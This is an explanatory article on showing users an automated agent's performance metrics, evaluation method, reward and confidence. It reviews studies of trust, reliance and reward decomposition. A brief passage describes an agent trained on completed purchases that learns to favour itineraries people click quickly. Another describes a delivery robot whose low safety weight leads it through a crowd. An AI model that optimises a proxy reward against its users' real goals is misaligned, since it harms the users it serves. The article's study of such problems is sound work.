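# Showing users how an automated agent's performance is measured, and whether it helps them rely on it well

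## Performance metrics, rewards and appropriate reliance

An automated agent is a system that gives advice or takes actions on a user's behalf, such as a film recommender, a program that marks essays or an assistant that books travel. Users often want to know how well the agent does its work and what it is designed to achieve. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, have tested what happens when developers give users this information. It may make users more comfortable with an agent, and it may make them better at using its good work and catching its mistakes. Both outcomes matter, and one can occur without the other.

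### Four things a developer can disclose

A performance metric is a number that summarises how well an agent does on a set of tasks. For example, the developer of an agent that books flights and hotels from a short request might publish that it met the request in 80 out of 100 test bookings. Because this score covers the whole set, a traveller cannot tell from it whether a particular booking is good or bad.

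The developer might also explain how it computed the score, including which tasks it used, how it awarded credit and who did the grading. Results from a hundred weekend trips between large cities are a weak guide to how well an agent would book a month away with two children and a ferry connection. A booking with the right dates but the wrong airport could count as half right or as a failure. The graders could be the developer's staff, paying customers or another program. Two agents with the same 80% score can look very different to a user who knows these details.

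The reward is the signal that an agent is trained to maximise, and it need not match the score used to measure the agent's performance. A developer could score a booking agent on whether trips meet the request but train it on whether customers complete a purchase. The agent may then learn to favour itineraries that people click through quickly. When a reward combines several factors, such as price and journey time, reward decomposition can split it into named parts to show which ones counted in favour of a choice.

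The last measure is the confidence score, the agent's estimate of how likely a particular answer or action is to be right, such as a 90% chance that an itinerary fits the request. The score is useful to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the bookings the agent makes at 90% confidence turn out right. It doesn't explain the agent's reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment in which 131 students chose uninhabited vehicles for missions with the help of an automated adviser, treated confidence as a separate disclosure from transparency, which concerns the grounds for the advice rather than its statistical uncertainty.

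### Trust, comfort and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later studies still take as their starting point, distinguishes trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's advice or leaving it to work unchecked. Lee and See connected the two with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. The chain can break at several points. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or someone with little faith in their own ability may rely on a system they do not much trust.

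Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked for a single trust rating from 0 to 10 after every decision, to track how trust changed. Other questionnaires measure the intention to rely on a system, which follows trust but is not yet reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared two interfaces for industrial work, asked participants how willing they were to rely on each system in future.

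Comfort is a user's reported ease with using or depending on an agent, and it is also measured by questionnaire. Few studies measure it directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, defines comfort as ease and lack of stress during the interaction. Its tally of what the experiments measured includes trust, satisfaction, enjoyment and mental demand, but not comfort. Much of the evidence on comfort therefore has to come from related measures.

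None of these ratings can replace a record of what users did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Schemmer and colleagues found a change in behaviour with no visible change in trust. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI, and half of them also saw highlights of the words that most influenced the AI's verdict. Average trust was 4.40 with the highlights and 4.45 without. Yet participants who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice took that advice 39% of the time with the highlights and 30% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

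Trust can still affect reliance considerably. When Srinivasan and Thomason gave medical doctors a simulated diagnostic assistant, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses while their trust was high, compared with 8% while it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

### How researchers count reliance

The simplest counts come from Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, whose experiments also separated stated accuracy (the share of correct answers that users hear the agent achieved in earlier tests) from observed accuracy (the share they see it achieve in use). Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. They first gave their own answer, then saw the model's, and then could change their minds.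 Two fractions summarise what they did:

Agreement fraction = tasks where the user's final answer matches the agent's ÷ all tasks

Switch fraction = tasks where the user first disagreed and then changed to the agent's answer ÷ tasks where the user first disagreed

Suppose a user faces 100 tasks, initially agrees with the agent on 60, and switches to its answer on 10 of the other 40. The agreement fraction is 70%, but the user already agreed with the agent on 60 of those 70 tasks. The switch fraction, 10 out of 40 or 25%, better reflects the agent's influence. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves towards the agent's figure as a share of the gap between the user's first estimate and that figure. A traveller who expects a fare of 400 dollars, hears 500 from the agent and settles on 450 has given the advice a weight of one half.

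None of these measures takes account of whether the agent was right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it needs a count of each kind of error:

Over-reliance = wrong answers the user accepted ÷ all wrong answers the agent gave

Under-reliance = right answers the user rejected ÷ all right answers the agent gave

Studies differ in which tasks they count in these fractions. Srinivasan and Thomason count only tasks where the user first disagreed with the agent. Schemmer and colleagues also leave out tasks where the user and AI began with the same answer, because nobody can tell whose judgement the user then followed. Raees and Papangelis give versions that divide by all initial disagreements, whether the agent was right or wrong. An over-reliance rate of 20% in one paper may therefore not be comparable with 20% in another.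 The plain versions above suit agents such as the travel booker, whose users rarely plan the whole trip before looking at its proposal.

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and two users, Ana and Ben, each accept 70 of its answers.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 68 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 2 | 14 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 70% | 70% |
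| Over-reliance | 10% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 15% | 30% |
| Correct final answers, if every task has two options | 86 | 62 |

Ana and Ben rely on the agent equally often, and a study that recorded only their rate of acceptance would find no difference between them. But Ben accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, as he would if he drew lots. Ana can tell good answers from bad. The last row assumes yes-or-no tasks, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one. Ana then ends up with 86 correct answers, better than the agent's own 80, and Ben with 62. (A traveller who rejects a bad itinerary still has to find a good one, so with a booking agent Ana's gain would be smaller.)

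Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relation for two-option tasks. If the agent is right with frequency *p*, above one half, and a user who cannot tell right from wrong accepts a share *a* of its answers, the expected share of correct final answers is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

For Ben that is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. The result can never exceed *p*, so a user without discernment can at best match the agent, and only by accepting everything. With discernment, final accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 90% at 70% acceptance and an agent that is right 80% of the time.

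Ben's case also exposes a weakness in the usual definition. His over-reliance rate of 70% suggests that he should accept less, and yet he would gain 18 correct answers by accepting everything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found contradictions of this sort in published experiments. They trace them to a definition that mixes two failings: following the agent too often or too seldom overall, and following it on the wrong occasions. To separate the two they compare the user's payoff, *B*, with three others. *R* is what an ideal decision-maker would earn from the same information. *Rm* is what that decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the agent exactly as often as the user did when the two disagreed. *R0* is what comes of always following either the person or the agent, whichever is better on average. Then

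Reliance loss = (*R* − *Rm*) ÷ (*R* − *R0*)

Discrimination loss = (*Rm* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R0*)

If Ana and Ben gave the same initial answers and both kept every answer that the agent agreed with, their reliance loss is identical, so the whole gap between them is discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a user who misjudges the agent's general accuracy may only need to be told the figure. But a single figure for all tasks gives the user no reason to trust one answer more than another. It could persuade Ben to accept every answer, which would raise him from 62 to 80, but it could not make him perform like Ana. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the agent's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow whichever is better on average, the person or the agent.

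Experimenters can also mistake greater acceptance of an AI's advice for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more but did not measurably improve their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

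### What trust should rest on

Lee and See wrote about automation such as autopilots and factory controllers, which people sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. More trust would have helped the mills but made matters worse on the ship, so Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

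They describe the match in three ways. The level of trust should fit the level of capability, which they also call calibration, though here the term describes the user's attitude rather than a confidence score. Trust should also have resolution, so that a large change in capability brings a large change in trust. Finally, trust should be specific, so a traveller might reasonably trust the booking agent with flights but not hotels, or in an ordinary week but not during an airline strike.

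According to Lee and See, people build such trust from three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it operates and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is now doing the job they intended. People also infer one from another, for instance a sound method from a good record. Lee and See add that trust based on several kinds of information is sturdier than trust based on one. They also say that trust that comes from understanding an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability, but the evidence for this last claim comes from research on relationships between people.

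The score, the account of how the developer computed it, and the confidence score all belong under performance in this scheme. The account belongs there because it describes the test rather than the workings of the agent, and it shows how far the score applies to the task at hand. The confidence score applies to a single case, so it is the only one of the four disclosures that could help Ben judge which answers to rely on. The reward belongs mainly under purpose, but it records what the developer trained the agent to maximise, which may differ from what the developer wanted. For example, a developer who wanted satisfied travellers may have rewarded completed purchases.

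The traveller learns least about the agent's process. A reward gives some hint of why an agent favours one itinerary over another, but none of the four shows which flights the agent searched or discarded. Lee and See recommended that designers show such intermediate results in a form that operators can follow.

These differences lead to three views of what users need to see. The first is that users most need to know how well an agent performs, since a sound record is the best guide to when to depend on it. The second is that an agent can score well on a bad objective, so users need to see what it is rewarded for. The third view comes from advocates of inspectability, the degree to which users can examine an agent's data, objective, steps or results for themselves. They argue that no summary can replace being able to check and correct the agent's work.

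## The case for showing users how well an agent performs

Anyone who uses an agent has to decide which tasks to give it and how closely to check the results. People who put performance first argue that nobody can make these decisions well without knowing how often the agent succeeds, and simple arithmetic supports this. They can also point out that users ask for this information. Several groups of researchers have asked doctors, data scientists and builders of AI agents what they want to see.

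### Why the success rate matters

Suppose a traveller takes an hour to book a trip and values the hour at 40 dollars. Checking a trip that the agent has booked takes 15 minutes, worth 10 dollars. The check always exposes a bad booking, and the traveller then books the trip again from scratch. If the traveller doesn't check, a bad booking costs 300 dollars in new tickets and lost hotel nights. For an agent that succeeds with frequency *p*, the average cost of a trip in dollars is:

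Booking without the agent = 40

Using the agent and checking = 10 + (1 − *p*) × 40

Using the agent without checking = (1 − *p*) × 300

| Agent's success rate | Without the agent | With the agent, checking | With the agent, not checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 42 | 240 |
| 90% | 40 | 14 | 30 |
| 98% | 40 | 10.80 | 6 |

The traveller should ignore the agent if it succeeds less than 25% of the time. Between 25% and about 96%, using the agent and checking its work is cheapest, and above that, checking costs more than it saves. These limits vary from person to person. Someone travelling to a wedding, for whom a bad booking would cost 1,000 dollars, should check even an agent that succeeds 98% of the time. But every traveller needs a value for *p*, and can't get one from a description of how the agent searches for flights or what it is rewarded for.

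Travellers would take a long time to learn the success rate by using the agent. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, about 35% of people who let it book ten trips will see no failures. They might reasonably stop checking, and their average cost would then be 30 dollars a trip instead of 14. A developer who has run 1,000 test bookings can estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. Publishing the figure spares travellers from learning it through expensive mistakes, as long as the test trips resemble the ones people actually take.

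### What people ask to see

The most direct evidence that users want performance metrics comes from automated machine learning (AutoML), software that builds and compares predictive models with little human help. A bank might give it records of past loan applications and get back several models that predict whether to approve a new one. Someone at the bank then has to decide whether any of the models is good enough to use.

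In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) asked 20 students with machine learning experience to sort 27 cards from most to least important for trust. Each card named one kind of information that an AutoML tool could display. On average, the students ranked "View evaluation metrics" first, followed by visualisations of the models' performance, then how the software had prepared the raw data and what each column of the data meant.

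The students showed much less interest in where the metrics came from than in the metrics themselves. "See how data was split", the card closest to how a score is computed, came 24th. AutoML software normally builds a model from one part of the data and tests it on another. If the two parts overlap, the model may be tested on cases it has already learned from, which can make its score far too high. Users therefore need to know how the data was split to judge the score. The students may have assumed that a commercial tool would split it properly.

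*XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar exercise with a more varied group of 12 data scientists, 11 experts in other fields such as manufacturing and healthcare, and three AutoML researchers. The 26 participants ranked 24 cards by importance for establishing trust, where 1 was the highest rank. Performance metrics had an average rank of 3.3. The next card, a comparison of different models' performance and explanations, averaged 9.2.

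The groups disagreed about much of the other information. Data scientists gave an average rank of 6.7 to a view of all the steps in a model's processing, but experts from other fields gave it 16.2. These experts said they lacked the background to understand the algorithms in those steps. But they ranked performance metrics at 2.8, even higher than the data scientists' 4.6. This is a practical reason to show metrics, since people who cannot follow an agent's methods may still understand how often it is right.

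The two exercises are not fully independent, because Zöller and colleagues based their cards partly on earlier studies, including the one by Drozdal and colleagues. Both groups also asked what mattered for trust, which is not the same as what would help people decide when to follow a model's advice. Neither set of cards included the software's objective, so the rankings show that people preferred metrics to details of data and processing, but not whether they would prefer metrics to information about an agent's reward.

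Interviews give a better idea of what doctors want to know about an AI, because the doctors can raise any subject they like. Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know about the AI's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view, and what its developers had designed it to optimise. They compared the AI to a colleague who gives a second opinion. They would learn what standards a colleague applied and how well those fitted their own.

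In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe these requests in more detail, as they arose when the team wrote training materials for an AI assistant. Pathologists wanted to know how well the assistant performed overall and on the kinds of tissue that people find difficult. They wanted to know who had supplied the correct answers for its training data, and whether it tended to grade cancers as too severe or not severe enough. They also asked whether the developers had tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible or to raise few false alarms.

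The pathologists had a good reason to ask about the objective. If the assistant wrongly marks healthy tissue as cancer, the pathologist can look at the tissue and correct the mistake. But if it misses a tumour, nothing draws the pathologist's attention to it. An overall accuracy figure counts both errors the same. After hearing these concerns, the team adjusted the model to put more weight on finding every patch of tumour. The pathologists' requests therefore support disclosing objectives as well as performance.

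Other health professionals have also asked for more than the usual scores. In *Improving Health Professionals* (2024), a study of how to introduce medical staff to AI systems, participants wanted benchmark information, an explanation of the practical benefits, and a chance to try the system, which they hoped would help them put its performance in context.

Doctors under severe time pressure may want different information. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, surveyed 19 physicians about a display for treating badly injured children in an emergency department. Most wanted the display to show the recommended treatment, the probability that the patient would need it, and the patient information the model used. Mastrianni and colleagues did not list the model's performance among the things most physicians wanted. This need not contradict the pathologists,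 who wanted to know the AI's strengths and limitations before they began to use it. A doctor treating a critically injured child has no time to study a model's record, but could have learned about it beforehand in training.

### What users of AI agents say

A person decides what to do with the advice or models that medical assistants and AutoML tools produce, but an agent that acts for its user may raise different concerns. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied testers of CALO, an experimental office assistant that learned from its users. They identified eight themes that affected the testers' trust, and concluded that most of the testers' concerns could be met if such agents could explain themselves. This is evidence that people want information before they depend on an agent, but Glass and colleagues recommended explanations rather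 than scores.

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent kind of system, in which several AI agents work together. They interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built such systems and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had other jobs, such as product management. The researchers asked what transparency meant to them.

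Some participants came close to treating transparency as a matter of metrics. One wanted fact-checking tools and measures that would let people verify what the agents had written, including a measure of how biased the text was. Another wanted developers to publish their code and their models' results on standard benchmarks. This participant had also experimented with showing users the model's confidence in each reply, and had considered letting them hide replies below a confidence level they chose.

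A third participant thought users would first respond to a new system by saying "prove it". This participant believed that companies need to be convinced a system works before they will care much about transparency, and that they start to demand transparency once they depend on the system. If so, evidence of performance matters most when people are deciding whether to adopt an agent, and other kinds of information become more important later.

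Most of the 13 participants had other priorities. They asked for logs of what each agent had done, diagrams of how the agents communicated, or a plain statement of what the system could not do. Naik and colleagues classified only one participant's view of transparency as based on metrics. All 13 worked for the same company, and they were often guessing what less technical users would want. The interviews show that some experienced users of agents want performance figures, but not that most prioritize them.

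### Why metrics may not be enough

The students who ranked metrics first in the study by Drozdal and colleagues also took part in an experiment whose results complicate the case for metrics. The researchers had begun with a pilot study, in which four computer science students spent half an hour with each of four commercial AutoML tools. None of the students felt they understood what the tools were doing. One said, "I have no idea what was done to the data." The researchers therefore designed two additions to IBM's AutoAI and tested them in the experiment with the 20 students.

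Each student looked at printed screenshots of the tool's results for a loan-approval task, in which it had produced four models. The basic version showed performance metrics for each model and a table of its correct and incorrect predictions. Half of the students also saw a version that added charts of the data the tool had used. The other half saw one that added a diagram of feature engineering, the process of creating new variables from the original ones, such as a ratio of debt to income. Each student saw the two versions in random order. After each version, the students said whether they trusted any of the models enough to use it in practice, and rated their trust in the tool and their understanding of it.

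| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) | Students who would use a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with metrics | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3 of 20 |
| Basic plus charts of the data | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7 of 10 |
| Basic plus diagram of feature engineering | 4.2 | 4.0 | 9 of 10 |

Three of the 20 students would use any of the models with the basic version, compared with 16 with one of the additions. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 across the two extended versions, a large and statistically significant increase. The difference between the two additions was too small to be significant with only ten students in each group.

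All three versions included metrics, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing them. Students given only the charts or the diagram might well have refused to use the models too. But the results do suggest that metrics alone were not enough to persuade most students, who turned the models down despite having the information they ranked highest.

It is also unclear from the experiment whether the students were right to change their minds. The additions described the models more fully but did not improve them. Depending on whether the models were good enough to use, the extra information either corrected the students' excessive caution or made them too trusting. The students were also answering a hypothetical question, and because each saw both versions, some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to prefer the fuller one.

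Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested XAutoML, their tool for explaining the results of AutoML software. The 26 participants first saw a typical set of results, which included a description of the best model and its validation loss, a measure of its error on data it had not learned from. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that they would trust a model built by AutoML averaged 2.65, and their agreement that they had enough information to decide whether to use the model averaged 2.31. After about 40 minutes with XAutoML, the averages were 3.96 and 4.00.

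Better information about performance may explain part of this increase. XAutoML showed several performance metrics, a breakdown of each model's errors, and simplified versions of the models that people could follow. Participants' agreement that they understood the model's quality rose from 3.04 to 4.42. They had apparently learned little from the validation loss, even though it is a performance metric, perhaps because few people know what counts as a good value. The study had no comparison group, so the time participants spent with the results may also have made a difference.

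Cai and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they gave the pathologists common metrics such as precision, the share of the AI's positive findings that are correct, and recall, the share of actual cases that it finds. The pathologists did not know how to use these figures. To decide when to follow the AI, they needed to compare its performance with their own on particular kinds of cases, but they did not know their own error rates. They found it more useful to start from their own opinion. For example, a pathologist who thought a cancer belonged in grade group 2 wanted to know how likely that grade was to be too high, and how likely the AI was to make the same mistake.

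The team therefore compared the AI's grades with those of general pathologists working without it. The AI was especially good at telling grade group 1, the least serious, from grade group 2, while pathologists sometimes placed group 1 cancers in group 2. The team used this finding to write a simple rule that is based entirely on measured performance but contains no numbers. Under the rule, pathologists who were unsure between the two groups should consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it had chosen group 1.

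These results suggest that users need to know how often an agent succeeds, but that a single figure may not be enough for them to act on. The figure is more useful when it is broken down by type of task and compared with what users could achieve by themselves. In the booking example, the traveller can use the agent's success rate only by weighing it against what it would take to book the trip personally.

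### Accuracy as a legal requirement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell users how accurate those systems are. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and requires providers to state that level and the metrics they used to measure it in the instructions for use.

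Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must describe how the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for. This is meant to let users interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, which comes close to the argument that people cannot rely on a system sensibly without knowing how well it works.

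The Act requires providers to tell users a system's intended purpose, but what the system is designed to optimise belongs in the technical documentation, which providers keep for the authorities. The Act sets no general minimum for accuracy and prescribes no particular metric. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, not to the people it affects. A bank would learn how accurate its credit-scoring system was, but a loan applicant would have no right under these two articles to see the figure. An ordinary travel-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk.

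These duties have not yet taken effect, so it is too early to say whether the required disclosures will help anyone. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

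### Whether people use what they ask for

Much of the case for metrics rests on what people say they want, but people may ask for information they would not use and overlook information that would change their minds. The students in the study by Drozdal and colleagues ranked knowledge of feature engineering 25th out of 27 items. Yet nine of the ten students who saw a diagram of it were willing to use one of the models, compared with seven of the ten who saw charts of the data, which matched the item ranked sixth. These groups are too small to show that the diagram worked better, but a designer who followed the rankings would have left the diagram out.

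People may also forget information they asked for. In the study by Cai and colleagues, 20 pathologists graded prostate biopsies over eight weeks and received a short summary of the training materials each week. At the end, 17 of them answered questions about the materials. Many said the rule about grade groups 1 and 2 was the most valuable thing they had learned, but eight of the 17 did not mention it.

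The same study also offers a reply to the objection, because the pathologists who remembered the rule seem to have used it. With the AI's help, they graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for those who did not mention the rule. Without the AI, the two groups did about equally well (71% and 69%), which suggests that those who remembered the rule were not simply better pathologists. Several also described using the rule, for instance to reconsider a diagnosis when the AI had suggested a lower grade.

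Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, and they did not randomly assign pathologists to learn the rule. The pathologists who remembered the rule may have been more interested in the AI and more attentive to its suggestions in general. Still, the result shows how information about performance could improve people's decisions, not just make them feel better informed.

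Some participants in the XAutoML study used performance information to reject a model. At first, people with little knowledge of machine learning tended to be confident that the model they were given would do its job. Once they could examine its performance metrics and a simplified version of how it worked, most of the experts from other fields quickly discarded the model the software had recommended. Because they saw both kinds of information together, their decisions cannot be attributed to the metrics alone.

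Supporters of disclosure can also reply that their main argument does not depend on what people ask for. A traveller who never asks about an agent's success rate, and stops checking its bookings too soon, is still harmed by its mistakes. However, the argument requires that people change what they do when they learn the rate. To test this, researchers have to tell people different accuracy figures and record how often they follow the agent's advice, because surveys and card-sorting exercises cannot establish whether behaviour changes.

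## The case for showing users what an agent is rewarded for

A success rate shows how often an agent met someone's standard on the tasks that person chose to test. It gives users little idea of what the agent will sacrifice when their wishes conflict, and even less in situations nobody has tested. A booking agent that satisfied 80% of test travellers might respond to an airline strike by protecting either the arrival time or the price. Advocates of disclosing the reward argue that it would help travellers predict this choice, because training on a reward teaches an agent which trade-offs to make. The pathologists wanted the same kind of information when they asked whether developers had tuned a cancer assistant to miss few tumours or to raise few false alarms.

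### How reward decomposition works

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total. In simple cases the number comes from a formula that gives each feature of the situation a weight and adds up the results. For a delivery robot in situation *s*, the formula might be:

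*R*(*s*) = *w*₁ × minutes saved − *w*₂ × battery used − *w*₃ × risk to pedestrians

Publishing the reward weights would be the simplest form of disclosure, but users could easily misread them. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Pacman, a game in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. One agent received a reward of 1 for eating a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, and at least 20 for a ghost that a power pill had made edible. It still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them.

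Reward decomposition avoids this problem by showing how much reward the agent expects from each source. Many agents learn a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and they choose the action with the highest value. To explain these choices, the developer first divides the reward into named parts. During training, the agent learns a separate function *Qc*(*s*, *a*) for each part *c*, which estimates future reward of that kind alone. The overall estimate is the sum:

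*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the sum over all parts *c* of *Qc*(*s*, *a*)

A display can then draw the parts as bars, with expected gains above a line and expected losses below it. Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between two routes:

| Part of the expected reward | Route A | Route B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +8 | +5 | −3 |
| Battery | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Safety | −3 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
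| Total | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The robot takes route B. A customer who saw only the totals would learn that route B scored higher, 3.5 to 3, but not why. The bars show that route B is slower, and that its advantages in safety and battery use together outweigh the delay. They also show that the decision was close. If the developer had given safety half as much weight, route A would have scored 4.5 and route B 3.75, and the robot would have taken the faster, more dangerous route.

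Suppose a second company sells a robot with that lower safety weight, and both companies test their robots at night on empty pavements. With nobody to endanger, the safety part is zero, so route A scores 6 and route B scores 4 for both robots. They take the same routes and earn the same on-time score. When the robots first go out as the schools close, the first company's robot takes route B and the second company's drives through the crowd on route A. Customers could have anticipated this difference from the two safety weights, but not from the published scores.

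Another advantage of the bars is that they come from the same sums the agent uses to choose its actions. Many other explanations come from a separate program that a developer applies after training, and that program may describe the agent wrongly. Splitting the reward also does not necessarily make the agent perform worse. In a driving task, Septon and colleagues found that an agent with a split reward performed about as well as the ordinary version.

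### Experiments with reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four objects on a map, 14 times in all. The agent gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. Participants predicted each attack and then saw what the agent did. One group was then shown bars for six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort. Another was shown saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group was shown both, and a control group saw only the agent's moves and their results.

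At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions, and Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the control group. Across all groups, participants who had seen bars also scored significantly higher than those who had not (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086). The bars therefore probably helped, though the experiment was too small to show that they help much by themselves.

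Some participants also used the bars to find a flaw that was almost invisible in the agent's play. The agent never appeared to attack an ally unless it had no other option, but when it considered attacking enemies, it often predicted heavy penalties for harming allies. It had learned these predictions during training, when it sometimes attacked at random to explore the game. Eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars. This is the best experimental support for the claim that a reward display can reveal something a score would not show, although most people who saw the bars did not spot the flaw.

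Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At one decision point, every participant who had seen only the bars predicted the wrong attack. That decision depended mainly on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps drew attention to. At three other decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything on the screen, while people in the control group could succeed with a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

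Septon and colleagues asked people to work out what an agent prioritised, a task closer to the purpose of the bars. They trained four driving agents with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and three Pacman agents with different preferences for pills and ghosts. After exclusions, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159. For each agent, participants judged which of two things it gave more priority to, or whether it had no preference. Some saw reward bars beside still images of the agent, and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers also varied whether the scenes showed important decisions or were a random sample.

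In both studies, people who saw the bars identified the agents' priorities significantly more often. The bars clearly helped even with some difficult comparisons. One driving agent received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants recognised which it preferred 44% to 55% of the time with bars, depending on the scenes they saw, and 18% to 26% of the time without. The bars helped less with a Pacman agent that slightly preferred ghosts to normal pills, where accuracy was 20% to 31% with bars and 12% to 30% without.

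These results come from a favourable test of reward bars, because participants could read many of the answers directly from the display. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. A customer of the delivery company has a harder job, because they must understand that the robot favours safety over speed and also judge whether it has estimated the danger on a particular street correctly.

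### Making reward explanations easier to use

The agents in these experiments had between three and six kinds of reward, but a real robot might have dozens. Researchers have looked for ways to shorten the explanation and to test what people still understand afterwards.

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argued that people can teach a robot its goals faster if they can see where it has misunderstood them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives this idea some support. Participants corrected a robot by physically guiding it through a task. When they were given explanations based on features of the robot's learned reward, the robot learned a better reward from their demonstrations, but only when the researchers also adjusted how much weight each demonstration received. The explanations did not reduce the participants'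 workload. Some participants preferred to watch the path that was best under the robot's learned reward, because they found it easier to correct a concrete mistake.

To measure how well people understand a reward, Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed and tested four measures, which fell into two groups. One group concerns the features of the reward and their weights, and the other concerns the behaviour that the reward should produce. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure from each group. The first asks people to rank the features by importance and compares every pair:

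Feature ranking = pairwise comparisons found in both the true ranking and the user's ÷ all different comparisons found in either

Suppose the delivery robot's true order is safety, time, battery, and a customer thinks it is safety, battery, time. They agree on two pairs and disagree on one. The two rankings contain four different comparisons between them, so the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The second measure asks people to carry out the task as the agent should:

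Best demonstration = 1 − (reward of the best path − reward of the user's path) ÷ (reward of the best path − reward of the worst path)

If the best path earns 4 points, the worst earns −4 and the customer's path earns 2, the score is 0.75. Someone could do well on the first measure by memorising a list of priorities and still do badly on the second, which is closer to a test of predicting what the agent will do.

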